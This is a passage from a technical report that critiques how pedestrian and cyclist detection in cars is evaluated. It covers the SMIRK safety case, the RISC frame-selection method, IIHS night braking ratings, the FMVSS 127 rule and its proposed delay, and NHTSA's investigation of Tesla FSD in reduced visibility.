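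The safety cage caused a different problem, which the published slices only partly reveal. It rejected 2,762 correct detections, of which 2,546 showed the only male figure in the test, a road worker. All the rejections happened within 50 metres. He appears in about 29,000 images at that distance, so SMIRK missed him in roughly 9% of them and would have failed the 7% limit. None of the three people in the training images was a road worker, and the cage may have rejected him because his clothing differed from theirs. Once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so one bad image can prevent braking altogether.

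Borg and colleagues considered children the most troublesome slice and checked them separately against the requirements. Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, farther than the pass marks cover. Within 50 metres, the miss rate was only 0.8%.

Another pass mark was loosened between the requirements and the results. Originally, the system could miss a pedestrian in more than one image in at most 1% of five-image sequences. The results table raises this limit to 3%. With the safety cage on, the figure was 2.3%, which meets the new limit but not the original.

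The number of images also overstates coverage. All 208,884 test images show one of three people or a simple shape such as a cube, and little else in the simulated scenes changes except the clouds. The slice for children contains one boy on 616 simulated walks. It shows how distance and angle affect detection of this boy, but an interval based on 67,534 images would be meaningless for children in general.

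In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked for the pedestrian in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 metres ahead, and the car could not stop in time. SMIRK avoided hitting the road worker in all four scenarios that included him. The researchers chose the 25 scenarios from 2,430 combinations of the pedestrian's appearance, speed, direction, distance and starting side, and the car's speed. Each pair of values from two of these properties occurs at least once. This covers joint slices of two properties with few tests, but can miss a failure that requires a combination of three.

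### What the standards require

ISO 21448, which was still a draft when Borg and colleagues applied it, deals with hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken. Developers must identify conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, which for a camera would include poor light. They test the system in the dangerous situations they know about, then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the remaining ones are. Developers decide for themselves what evidence to collect, and they must argue that it is sufficient.

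The international specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in production road vehicles in more detail, with separate sections on dataset requirements, dataset verification and threshold design. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies it to traffic-sign detection. The developer first defines the input space, which includes the operating conditions and the kind of images the camera supplies. If the detector meets its requirements in only part of that space, the developer must report this to the team responsible for the larger system. The developer must also list the known weaknesses and the conditions in which they occur, in effect a list of failing slices. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that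 weaknesses found during operation should lead to further requirements.

UL 4600, an American standard, applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision, so it would not cover SMIRK. Its scope, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, includes the effects of incomplete or biased training and test data. If the vehicle depends on a structured environment, the safety case must disclaim unstructured ones. But UL's *Intent and key principles* states that the standard has no pass or fail criteria for safety.

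A developer could therefore follow all three documents and still have to choose an acceptable miss rate for cyclists at night. SMIRK didn't need one because its safety case excludes both cyclists and night driving. Such an exclusion protects people only if the system recognizes when it is outside the conditions its safety case covers. An early version of the safety cage, which examined whole images, showed promise at detecting nightfall. The final version examines only the area around a detected object, because whole images contained too much background for the cage to reject the simple shapes.

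### Choosing 200 frames from 1,000

Even when developers know which slices matter, they may not have time to inspect every image. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes a way to choose which images to examine and to report gaps in the evidence. In RISC, short for Risk-Informed Slice Coverage, a language model first suggests hazardous conditions, and an engineer reviews the list. The software then tags frames that may show these conditions, using simple signals such as brightness or the size of a detected person.

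Each slice has a weight, which in principle is proportional to

severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability

Severity is how bad a miss could be, exposure is how plausible the condition is on the road, and overreliance is the risk that good average results make people trust the system too much. Hüger defines detectability as how difficult the condition is to detect, but the formula makes sense only if a higher value means the condition is easier to detect. Otherwise, harder conditions would receive lower weights.

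A frame's risk score is the sum of its slices' weights. The method can add a term for uncertainty, but the published scores match the weights alone. Hüger tried RISC on 1,000 front-camera frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset. He compared its 200 highest-ranked frames with 200 random ones and 200 chosen by a simple hand-written rule. The table gives the number of frames in each slice.

| Slice | Weight | All 1,000 | Random 200 | Simple rule 200 | RISC 200 |
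|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person near or overlapping a vehicle | 0.23 | 122 | 30 | 24 | 122 |
| Night or low light | 0.19 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 249 | 47 | 46 | 166 |
| Glare | 0.11 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Crowd | 0.08 | 26 | 4 | 7 | 25 |
| Motion blur | 0.05 | 100 | 19 | 23 | 21 |

A frame with a small pedestrian, a crowd and a person near a vehicle scores 0.46, the highest in the test. A glare frame with no other tag scores 0.11 and ranks below every frame with a small pedestrian. There were more than enough small-pedestrian frames to fill the remaining places, so RISC selected none of the three glare frames, while the simple rule selected all of them.

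The weights are judgements, and the paper does not give the four factor values behind them. Hüger explains that glare and blur have low weights because they were less frequent in these 1,000 frames. However, night has almost four times the weight of blur, even though there were 100 blurred frames and only two night frames. Basing weights on the available frames is also risky, because a hazard that nobody had recorded could receive a low priority for that reason alone.

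### Where the 98.5% comes from

Hüger counts a frame as a critical failure if it belongs to at least one of the slices and the detector misses at least one pedestrian in it. Critical failures made up 34.0% of the random frames, 35.0% of those chosen by the simple rule and 98.5% of those chosen by RISC. Much of this nearly threefold difference follows from how Hüger defines a critical failure.

Only 366 of the 1,000 frames belong to a slice. A random set of 200 will contain about 73 of them, so its expected rate of critical failures cannot exceed 36.6%. The random set had 68 critical failures. If it contained the expected 73 slice frames, the detector missed somebody in about 93% of them, compared with 98.5% for RISC. Choosing 200 of the 366 slice frames at random, without weights, might therefore have worked nearly as well. Hüger's other measure multiplies each critical failure by the risk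 score RISC used to select the frame, so it also favours RISC.

RISC's frames also contain more pedestrians, so the detector has more chances to miss one. The 166 selected frames with a small-pedestrian tag contain 2,210 labelled pedestrians, or about 13 per frame. The detector in this test, YOLOv8n, found 13.5% of them. At that rate, it would miss at least one person in 98% of frames with only two pedestrians.

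Recall was higher on RISC's supposedly difficult set (12.7%) than on the random set (4.5%). Hüger attributes this to RISC selecting frames with more pedestrians and more frames in which the detector had found at least one. The second reason exposes a flaw in the selection, because the tags for small pedestrians, crowds and people near vehicles all come from the detector's output. If the detector finds nobody in a frame, that frame cannot receive any of these tags, even if ten people are crossing the road.

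A frame in which the detector reported nobody can enter the RISC set only through its brightness, glare or blur. Blur alone scores 0.05, and glare alone was not enough for selection. According to the published counts, every selected frame had a tag for a small pedestrian, a person near a vehicle, or night. The detector therefore reported a person in at least 198 of the 200 frames. Apart from the two night frames, RISC could not select a frame in which the detector missed everyone and reported nobody.

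Hüger acknowledges that the tags can share the detector's failures and that the recall figures do not measure the detector's general performance. Lidar or a different detector could supply the tags instead. A fairer comparison would count missed pedestrians in all frames, tagged or not, and include a set of frames chosen only because they contain many people. Adding some random frames to every audit would also help reveal failures that the tags don't capture, and Hüger recommends random controls for future work.

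### Two frames at night

Night has the second-highest weight in RISC, but the dataset contains only two night frames. The software selected both, and no ranking method could have added more.

Hüger's reporting rule for this situation requires the evaluator to publish the measured result and state when a slice has too little evidence. Hüger therefore describes night and glare as undercovered and leaves them out of the results by slice. Without that statement, a reader could easily take 98.5% as evidence that the audit had adequately tested night driving.

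The rule does not define how much evidence is enough. If the two night frames had each shown one pedestrian and the detector had found both, the 95% Wilson interval for the miss rate would still run from 0% to 66%. Even if the detector misses nobody, an evaluator needs at least 73 independent scenes to bring the upper end below a pass mark of 5%. Because night frames make up only 0.2% of the data, collecting 73 would require about 36,500 frames, and each of those 73 would also need to contain a pedestrian. Recording at night, or using BDD100K's night images, would be much more efficient.

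### Who sets the pass mark

The developer usually has to turn an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into a pass mark for the detector. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already done this. It argues that no such breakdown of risk exists yet for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves in some conditions but need a person to take over on request.

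Hawkins sketches a way to set a pass mark for stop signs. A safety analysis sets the number of signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that by the number of signs the car is likely to meet over the same distance gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. Engineers then consider how many images the software needs to recognize a sign and how far away the car must start braking. The resulting pass mark is correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Hawkins gives no figure for the permitted misses, so readers cannot check whether 95% is strict enough. A detector could also reach 95% while never finding one sign in 20, so for cyclists a pass mark should apply to each encounter rather than each frame.

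The same calculation can treat rare road users unfairly. Suppose a company accepts one missed cyclist per 100,000 kilometres of night driving. A car that encounters a cyclist every 1,000 kilometres can miss 1% of them and stay within that limit, while a car that encounters one every 10,000 kilometres can miss 10%. Each cyclist the second car encounters could then be ten times as likely to be missed. A maximum miss rate per encounter would prevent this.

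*What should AI see?* (2022) proposes using public opinion to decide what a perception system should prioritize. The resulting system detected more of the pedestrians who mattered most for safety than the alternative did, with almost the same false-positive rate. This approach may help decide which errors are worse, but it cannot show how often a car will stop in time.

A developer could instead require the detector to perform nearly as well on each slice as it does on average. This would reveal unequal performance, but it is a poor way to decide whether a system is safe. In the RISC experiment, the detector missed 87.3% of pedestrians in the selected frames and 95.5% in the random ones. The selected frames would pass such a requirement even though the detector missed most of the pedestrians in them.

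A relative pass mark can also fail an update that improves detection. Suppose an update lowers the overall miss rate from 4% to 2%, and the rate for cyclists at night from 8% to 6%. Cyclists at night were twice as likely as average to be missed before the update, and are three times as likely after it. The update would fail a mark of twice the average, even though the detector now misses fewer cyclists at night. An absolute limit is therefore better for deciding whether a slice passes, but the gap from the average is still useful for finding what to improve next.

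### A table for reporting results

The table below uses invented numbers to show how an evaluator could combine pass marks with coverage. Each scene shows a different person, and a miss means the detector failed to find that person in time for the car to stop. The slices do not overlap, and "pedestrians" here excludes people pushing bicycles.

| Slice | Independent scenes | Misses | 95% interval for miss rate | Pass mark | Verdict |
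|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians by day | 1,200 | 24 | 1.3–3.0% | 5% | Pass |
| Pedestrians at night | 400 | 12 | 1.7–5.2% | 5% | Not enough evidence |
| Cyclists by day | 300 | 5 | 0.7–3.8% | 5% | Pass |
| Cyclists at night, dry | 60 | 9 | 8.1–26.1% | 5% | Fail |
| Cyclists at night, rain | 0 | – | – | 5% | Not enough evidence |
| People pushing bicycles across the road at night | 8 | 0 | 0–32.4% | 5% | Not enough evidence |
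| All scenes | 1,968 | 50 | 1.9–3.3% | 5% | Pass |

A slice passes if its whole interval lies below the pass mark and fails if the whole interval lies above it. Otherwise there is not enough evidence to decide. The overall result passes comfortably, although the detector fails on cyclists in the dark and nobody has tested it on cyclists in the rain.

The measured miss rate for pedestrians at night is 3%, but 400 scenes are slightly too few for a pass. If the rate stayed at 3%, the evaluator would need about 460 scenes.

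The evaluator should fix the slices, pass marks and confidence threshold before testing. Otherwise a limit can loosen between the requirements and the results, as one did for SMIRK. The report also needs a separate limit on false alarms by day and at night, since a detector that reports cyclists in shadows could still pass every row of the table.

The developer should treat a slice with too little evidence as unproven when deciding where the car may operate. In this example, the developer would have to exclude night driving until further tests support it. Excluding only cyclists at night would not work, because the developer cannot control whom the car meets on the road.

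## Braking tests with pedestrians and cyclists in the dark

SMIRK was tested only in a simulator. On a test track, evaluators drive a production car towards a dummy and see whether the car stops. They choose the target, its path and speed, the car's speed and the light level, so they can create a slice physically instead of selecting it from recorded data. Because every run starts from the same situation, they don't have to correct the results for differences in how far away the people were.

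A track test measures a driver-assistance system's whole braking function, not just the detector. If a car hits the dummy, the camera may have missed it, the tracker may have misjudged its path, or the manufacturer may have set the brakes to act late to avoid false alarms. The result is closer to what matters on the road than an AP score, but it is less useful for working out what to fix. In all the cars below, the driver remains responsible for braking, and the tests show what the car does if the driver doesn't brake.

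### Night ratings for pedestrian braking

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, has rated vehicles' automatic braking for pedestrians in daylight since 2019. It found that vehicles with this feature had over a quarter fewer pedestrian crashes than vehicles without it, but it found no difference on unlit roads at night. About three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths occur at night. IIHS therefore added a night test and announced the first ratings in *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022).

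The light on the track must stay below 1 lux, which IIHS compares to a full moon. In one scenario, an adult dummy crosses the road while the car approaches at 12 or 25 mph (19 or 40 km/h). In the other, the dummy walks along the edge of the lane and the car approaches at 25 or 37 mph (40 or 60 km/h). Testers do each run five times on dry pavement, with dipped and high beams separately, and average the reduction in speed. The score gives more weight to the beam that is more likely to be on, and a car that switches on its high beams automatically gets an adjustment.

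| Night rating | Vehicles | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Superior | 4 | Avoided the dummy at all but the highest speed |
| Advanced | 7 | Most avoided it up to 25 mph on high beams but struggled on dipped beams |
| Basic | 8 | Some avoided it at low speeds, none at the higher speed in either scenario |
| No credit | 4 | Slowed little or not at all in several scenarios |

Of the 23 vehicles, 19 earned a superior or advanced rating in daylight, but only 11 did at night. The four with top ratings at night were the Nissan Pathfinder, Ford Mustang Mach-E, Toyota Camry and Toyota Highlander. Only the Pathfinder avoided the dummy in every scenario with both low and high beams.

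Three of the eight basic ratings went to Volkswagens that use only radar. IIHS calculated their night ratings from daytime results, presumably because radar does not need light. Nine of the other 20 vehicles earned a basic rating or no credit, so the announcement's "more than half" is true only if the Volkswagens are included.

The night test omits one daytime scenario, in which a child runs out from behind parked cars, because few child pedestrians die at night. This is a sensible use of limited track time, but it means the ratings don't cover children in the dark, and the pedestrian detectors in Li and colleagues' audit missed most such children.

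Averaging the speed reduction can also hide the worst runs. A car that stops from 25 mph in four runs and hits the dummy at full speed in the fifth has an average reduction of 20 mph. So does a car that slows from 25 mph to 5 mph before hitting the dummy in all five. Even if a car stops every time, five runs are too few to rule out rare failures. If the runs were independent, five successes out of five would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 45%.

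These ratings are now four years old. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets vehicle safety standards, reported preliminary tests of 2025 models in a November 2026 press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The cars still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The release gives no figures for either condition, so it does not show how much night braking has improved since 2022.

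### Bicycles ahead and bicycles crossing

Cyclists have had less attention. Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2025), in *The crash reduction potential of automatic emergency braking systems*, note that nobody in the United States evaluates or requires automatic braking for bicyclists. They first examined US crash records from 2018 to 2022 to find out which situations a test should reproduce. The paths of car and bicycle crossed in 56% of police-reported crashes, but in 57% of fatal crashes both were travelling along the same line, as when a car hits a cyclist from behind. In a smaller set of 93 crashes with estimated speeds, cars were most often travelling at 20 km/h or less in crossing crashes and at 65 km/h or more in parallel ones.

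The researchers then tested a 2023 Toyota RAV4 and a 2023 Subaru Forester with a bicycle target.

| Situation | Car's speed | Light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle crossing at 15 km/h | 40, 50 and 60 km/h | Day | Avoided or nearly avoided |
| Slower bicycle ahead | 50, 60 and 70 km/h | Day | Avoided or nearly avoided |
| Slower bicycle ahead | 50, 60 and 70 km/h | Night, high beams | Avoided or nearly avoided |
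| Slower bicycle ahead | 50, 60 and 70 km/h | Night, dipped beams | Speed fell only marginally |

The last two rows differ only in the headlights, with the same car, bicycle and darkness. A single night score for these cars would average a near-complete success and a near-complete failure, so a useful slice has to state the headlight setting as well as the time of day.

The reach of dipped headlights does not seem to explain the failure by itself. Under the earlier dry-road assumptions, a car approaching at 70 km/h needs about 24 metres to slow to the bicycle's speed if the bicycle is travelling at 15 km/h. Dipped beams reach roughly twice that far, but they light the rider's body poorly, and the software may need several clear frames before it brakes. The tests cannot distinguish between these causes.

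Kidd and colleagues also did not test a crossing bicycle at night, which would have been the closest match to the crash in Tempe. Their results cover only two car models, so they show that cars with good daytime braking for cyclists can fail to brake for them in the dark, but not how often this happens across all cars.

The study estimates that systems that worked well in every crossing and parallel scenario could address 28,600 police-reported crashes and 600 fatal ones each year, about 90% of the crashes between one passenger vehicle and one bicyclist in the data. The estimate counts crashes of the relevant types, and no real system would prevent all of them. The two cars in the study would do little to prevent crashes in which a car on dipped beams approaches a cyclist from behind.

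NHTSA has run a larger series of tests with bicycle and motorcycle targets, but only in daylight. *An Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Automatic Emergency Brake System Responses* (Forkenbrock, Zeits and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four cars in more than 2,000 lux, at least two thousand times the light in the IIHS night test. The Cadillac Lyriq and Toyota Corolla Hybrid have a forward-facing camera and radar, while the Subaru Crosstrek and Tesla Model 3 rely on cameras.

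The bicycle was always directly ahead of the car, either in the middle of the car's path or a quarter of the car's width from its right side. In some runs, the car approached at up to 80 km/h while the bicycle stood still or rode at 20 km/h. In others, the car followed the bicycle at 20 or 30 km/h, from 12 or 40 metres behind, until the bicycle braked at about 3 m/s². The motorcycle tests were similar, but with following speeds of 50 and 80 km/h and harder braking. The drivers lifted their foot from the accelerator when the car warned them but never touched the brake.

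These runs took place in daylight, so darkness cannot explain any of the failures. Forkenbrock and colleagues list separately the runs in which a car hit a bicycle or motorcycle target while slowing at less than 0.25 g, about a third of the deceleration in hard braking on a dry road. Repeating the same runs at night with dipped headlights would show how much darkness adds to such failures.

To protect the equipment, testers generally ended a scenario without trying higher speeds once a car hit the target after losing less than half its speed. This can distort the average scores. For example, if all four cars stop from 50 km/h but two fail badly at 60, only the other two are tested at 70. If both stop, the success rate seems to rise from 50% to 100% as the test gets harder. Untested speeds should therefore count as unproven rather than be left out of the average. The testers also mistakenly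 left the Cadillac's warning on its earliest setting throughout the bicycle runs, while the other cars used their latest. An earlier warning can prompt the driver to lift off the accelerator sooner, which gives the car more time to slow down, so the Cadillac may have had a small advantage.

### What US rules require

NHTSA adopted its braking standard, FMVSS 127, in May 2024 in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. Pedestrian braking must operate at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h, and the car must not touch the dummy in the prescribed track tests, which take place in daylight and in darkness. According to the *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* by 4activeSystems, a company that makes test targets, the night tests use both dipped and high beams, so good performance on high beams alone would not be enough.

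The standard does not cover cyclists, so a car that did not respond to any bicycle could still comply. The current text in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, defines a test device for vehicles and a mannequin for pedestrians.

Carmakers objected mainly to the ban on any contact. In its reply to petitions against the rule, NHTSA (2024) rejected a request to permit contact at low speeds and another to allow repeated attempts, with a car passing if, for example, it succeeded in five of seven runs. The standard also sets no limit on how many tests the agency may run. The table shows the chance that a car passes seven runs of one test under each approach, assuming the runs are independent.

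| Chance of avoiding the dummy in one run | Pass if 5 of 7 succeed | Pass only if all 7 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 21% |
| 95% | 99.6% | 70% |
| 99% | Nearly 100% | 93% |

Under the carmakers' proposal, a car that hits a pedestrian in one run out of five would usually pass. Under the strict rule, a car that fails once in a hundred runs could fail any series, and if the agency ran ten such tests seven times each, the car would fail at least one of them about half the time. The strict rule gives carmakers a strong incentive to remove rare failures, but it also makes passing depend partly on how often the agency repeats the test. Anyone setting a pass mark for a dataset would have to decide in advance how to handle this dependence.

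The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main carmakers' group, sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule. The court put the case on hold while the government reviewed the standard (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for large manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032.

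The change is still a proposal, although the headline on the agency's press release calls it an extension. The legal deadline, as of December 2026, therefore remains September 2029. The public has 60 days from the proposal's publication to comment, which runs until at least late January 2027. *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, quotes the agency's main reason for the change, which is that carmakers might be unable to certify some cars in time and so could not sell them.

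Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, because the industry already had more than five years and about 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because nearly nine in ten of the new models that IIHS evaluated in 2022 offered pedestrian braking, yet many of those tested did badly in the dark. Those poor results also make the delay more dangerous for people on foot at night, since a car with a poor system may stay on the road for many years. In Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule But It's Not Strong Enough Advocates Warn* (2023), IIHS president David Harkey expected it to take several decades before 90% of vehicles on the road had pedestrian braking.

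A bill in Congress, the *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026* (H.R. 7353), would write the original September 2029 deadline into law. Representative Clarke of New York drafted it in February 2026. The bill would also make the government amend the standard so that automatic braking works in daylight and low light, over the whole range of speeds for pedestrian braking, and responds to cyclists, motorcyclists and other vulnerable road users. The systems would have to work for all colours of skin, clothing and protective gear.

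The amended standard would take effect later than the 2029 date. The government would have 180 days to begin work and two years to finish the rule, and carmakers would then have up to two years to comply. If the bill became law at the start of 2027, braking for cyclists might not be required until the middle of 2031.

The bill lists low light and cyclists as separate requirements. Its supporters presumably want cars to brake for cyclists in the dark, but a regulator could test with pedestrians at night and cyclists by day and claim to have covered both requirements. The bill also doesn't define "low light" or specify how much a car must slow down. The table shows that few of the tests and rules above specify cyclists in the dark.

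| Test or rule | Pedestrians in the dark | Cyclists by day | Cyclist ahead in the dark | Cyclist crossing in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS night ratings, 2022 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Study of two cars, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Federal two-wheeler tests, 2026 | No | Yes | No | No |
| FMVSS 127 | Yes | No | No | No |
| H.R. 7353 | Yes | Yes | Left to the regulator | Left to the regulator |

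Europe has done more than the United States to include cyclists in braking rules and ratings. UN Regulation No. 152, the braking rule that European countries apply, covers both cyclists and pedestrians, as do the ratings of Euro NCAP, a consumer testing programme.

### Better braking or better test scores

Carmakers respond to tests whose results buyers can see. IIHS made a good daytime pedestrian rating a condition of its Top Safety Pick award in 2020, and by 2022 half of the systems it tested earned the highest daytime rating. In another IIHS test, cars approached a stationary car at 70 km/h. NHTSA noted when it defended its standard that 10% of the 2023 models tested avoided the car in every run, compared with 56% of the 2024 models. IIHS may have tested different kinds of models in the two years, and a stationary car is an easier target than a pedestrian in the dark. Still, such a large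 change in one year suggests many carmakers could have improved sooner.

In arguing against the rule, the Alliance told NHTSA that cars from its 2023 tests proved little, because makers had designed them only to meet a voluntary commitment from 2016. This is more evidence that makers build only to the required level. If they do, their cars will tend to stay weak at whatever a test leaves out.

The government's five-star ratings could add to the pressure on carmakers. NHTSA decided in 2024 to include pedestrian braking in the ratings, starting with 2026 models, but NHTSA (2025) postponed this by a year. The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request* reports that the carmakers' group had complained that very few vehicles would earn the top ratings. The complaint is a reason to give carmakers some notice, but it also suggests that they expected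 the ratings to affect sales.

Makers risk tuning their systems to the test rather than to the broader task of avoiding people on the road. Eight of the 19 vehicles that IIHS rated superior or advanced by day fell below that level at night. Darkness is harder for cameras anyway, so the drop does not prove that makers had tuned their systems to the daytime test, but it shows that a good score in the published conditions can be a poor guide to performance in slightly different ones. Clothing could have a similar effect, as it may have for the road worker in the SMIRK tests.

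Dummies make tuning easier because they vary so little. A bicycle target has to resemble a real bicycle on radar as well as on camera, and the international standard that Forkenbrock and colleagues used covers the faint radar signal from turning wheels and pedalling legs. They checked how strongly their targets reflected radar but did not measure the signal from the wheels. They used two bicycle targets from different manufacturers, a simple protection against a system that has learned to recognize one product. A tester could also vary the dummy's clothes, size and walking speed between runs, and add a person pushing a bicycle.

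A rating organization can keep some of these variations secret until the day of the test. A regulator has less freedom, because US law requires safety standards to be stated in objective terms and manufacturers need to know how to comply. But it can publish a range of speeds and outfits, then test with any of them. Manufacturers would know what to prepare for without knowing which few runs would decide the result.

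False alarms are harder to test in this way. FMVSS 127 includes two tests for needless braking, and its definitions mention a steel plate of the kind that covers road works. A car that braked for no reason once every 10,000 kilometres would almost certainly pass both tests. Carmakers argue that the no-contact rule will make cars brake unpredictably, and Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, quotes John Bozzella, president of their trade group, saying so. That is possible, because a system that must never miss a dimly lit person has to brake on weaker evidence. Only records from many kilometres of night driving can show whether it happens, and NHTSA has asked for data on false braking in its proposal.

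On balance, the case for published night tests is strong, and the risk of tuning is a reason to vary them rather than drop them. IIHS could also check whether its ratings predict real crashes by repeating its crash study with the night scores included. If cars with superior night ratings hit fewer pedestrians on unlit roads than cars with poor ones, the test measures more than the ability to avoid a dummy. The comparison would have to account for headlights, because cars with good night ratings may also have better ones, which help the driver as well as the camera.

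## The US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance in reduced visibility

Track tests cover conditions chosen in advance, but NHTSA can also investigate cars already on the road and seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. Since October 2024 it has been examining Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone, and the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA has not determined that FSD has a defect.

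### From four crashes to nine

The first stage, a preliminary evaluation called PE24031, began on 17 October 2024 and covered about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of poor visibility with FSD on. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, and *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y.

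On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Its opening summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, still with one death, and six recent incidents that may be related. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, now including 2025 and 2026 models. That total includes every car equipped with FSD, regardless of how often its driver uses the system in fog, so dividing the number of crashes by it would not give a useful crash rate.

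An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes an investigation or seeks a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October 2026, lists neither a recall nor a closure for this investigation.

NHTSA learned of most of the nine crashes through reports that manufacturers must file under its Standing General Order when certain crashes involve driver assistance. None were reported through consumer complaints. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not submit its report until 27 June 2024. NHTSA (2025) began a separate audit of Tesla's late reports to check whether others were still missing or incomplete.

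NHTSA has also used the investigation to ask about Tesla's robotaxis. Sowetan's *US agency asks Tesla to answer questions on Texas robotaxi plan* (2025) reports that the agency asked how the robotaxis would respond to poor visibility. All nine crashes, however, involved the version that a driver supervises.

### Noticing that the cameras are impaired

In thick fog, a detector may report no objects, just as it would on an empty road. The car therefore needs a separate way to check whether its camera images are clear enough. Tesla introduced software for this, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021. The alleged defect is that this software fails to detect when the cameras are impaired and to warn the driver appropriately.

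| | Driver warned in time | Driver not warned in time |
|---|---|---|
| Object detected | The car can brake, and the driver is alert to the problem | The car can brake, but the driver may not know that its vision is impaired |
| Object missed | The driver may still be able to brake | A driver who relies on FSD may react too late |

A detector's miss rate covers the bottom row of this table and the alleged defect covers the right-hand column, so a crash can involve both. NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's answers that happened in similar conditions and in which the system did not detect the impairment or warned too late. In each crash, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Either a better detector or an earlier warning might have helped.

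In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, any warning came only immediately before impact. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 97 metres to stop. A car travelling at a constant 100 km/h covers that distance in 3.5 seconds, so a warning about a stationary obstacle must come at least that early. A driver who has been looking elsewhere would probably need longer.

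In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent on 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla for the time between each of these steps: fog or dust comes into view, the system recognizes it, the driver gets an alert, and FSD switches off. A score based on individual video frames could hide delays between these steps, as average precision (AP) does for detectors.

The alert also has to get the driver's attention. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. A correct alert fails if the driver overlooks it, even though the software's accuracy is unchanged. Drivers may also learn to ignore alerts that appear too often. NHTSA has asked how Tesla reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards.

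Drivers also need to know FSD's limits before they enter fog. In its first letter, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA suggested that drivers may not have realized they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain. In its 2026 letter, the agency listed 15 public statements and asked Tesla whether each was accurate. One was a reply by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, to a post that said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. He wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed him would have little reason to take over without an alert.

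### Why ordinary darkness does not count

Both letters define reduced visibility as circumstances, such as airborne particles or light sources, that the vehicle "cannot clear" and that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. According to a footnote, headlights may clear darkness, as wipers may clear rain. An ordinary clear night therefore does not count as reduced visibility, although fog at night does.

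The exclusion makes some sense for a warning system, because drivers would ignore an alert that came on every evening. But headlights do not make night the same as day for a camera. In Kidd and colleagues' track tests, two cars that braked well for a bicycle by day barely slowed for one at night with their headlights dipped. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that Musk has acknowledged that Tesla's cameras do not work optimally in the dark, giving small animals on unlit roads as an example.

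Suppose investigators had complete records of 100 FSD crashes: 55 on clear nights, 20 on clear days, 15 in daytime fog or dust, and 10 in daytime glare. NHTSA's definition would normally include only the last two groups, or 25 crashes. Counting darkness as reduced visibility would raise the total to 80. Without it, the count would include none of the night crashes, even if the detector had missed someone in all 55. The nine crashes therefore cannot show whether FSD detects pedestrians or cyclists well on an ordinary night, and a crash like the one in Tempe would probably fall outside the investigation.

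A crash in California just before midnight on 13 October 2026 is harder to classify. A Tesla entered a closed stretch of freeway and hit a parked police car. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he was asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed this. If FSD was on, darkness alone would not put the crash within the investigation's scope, but glare from the flares and emergency lights at the scene might.

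The definition also depends partly on how well FSD performs, because a condition counts as reduced visibility only if it prevents proper classification. Suppose FSD fails to classify another vehicle on 100 of 1,000 foggy drives. If only those 100 drives count, its failure rate in reduced visibility is 100%, although it failed on 10% of the foggy drives. Measuring visibility in metres, independently of the detector, would avoid this problem.

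NHTSA changed other definitions between the two letters.

| | November 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
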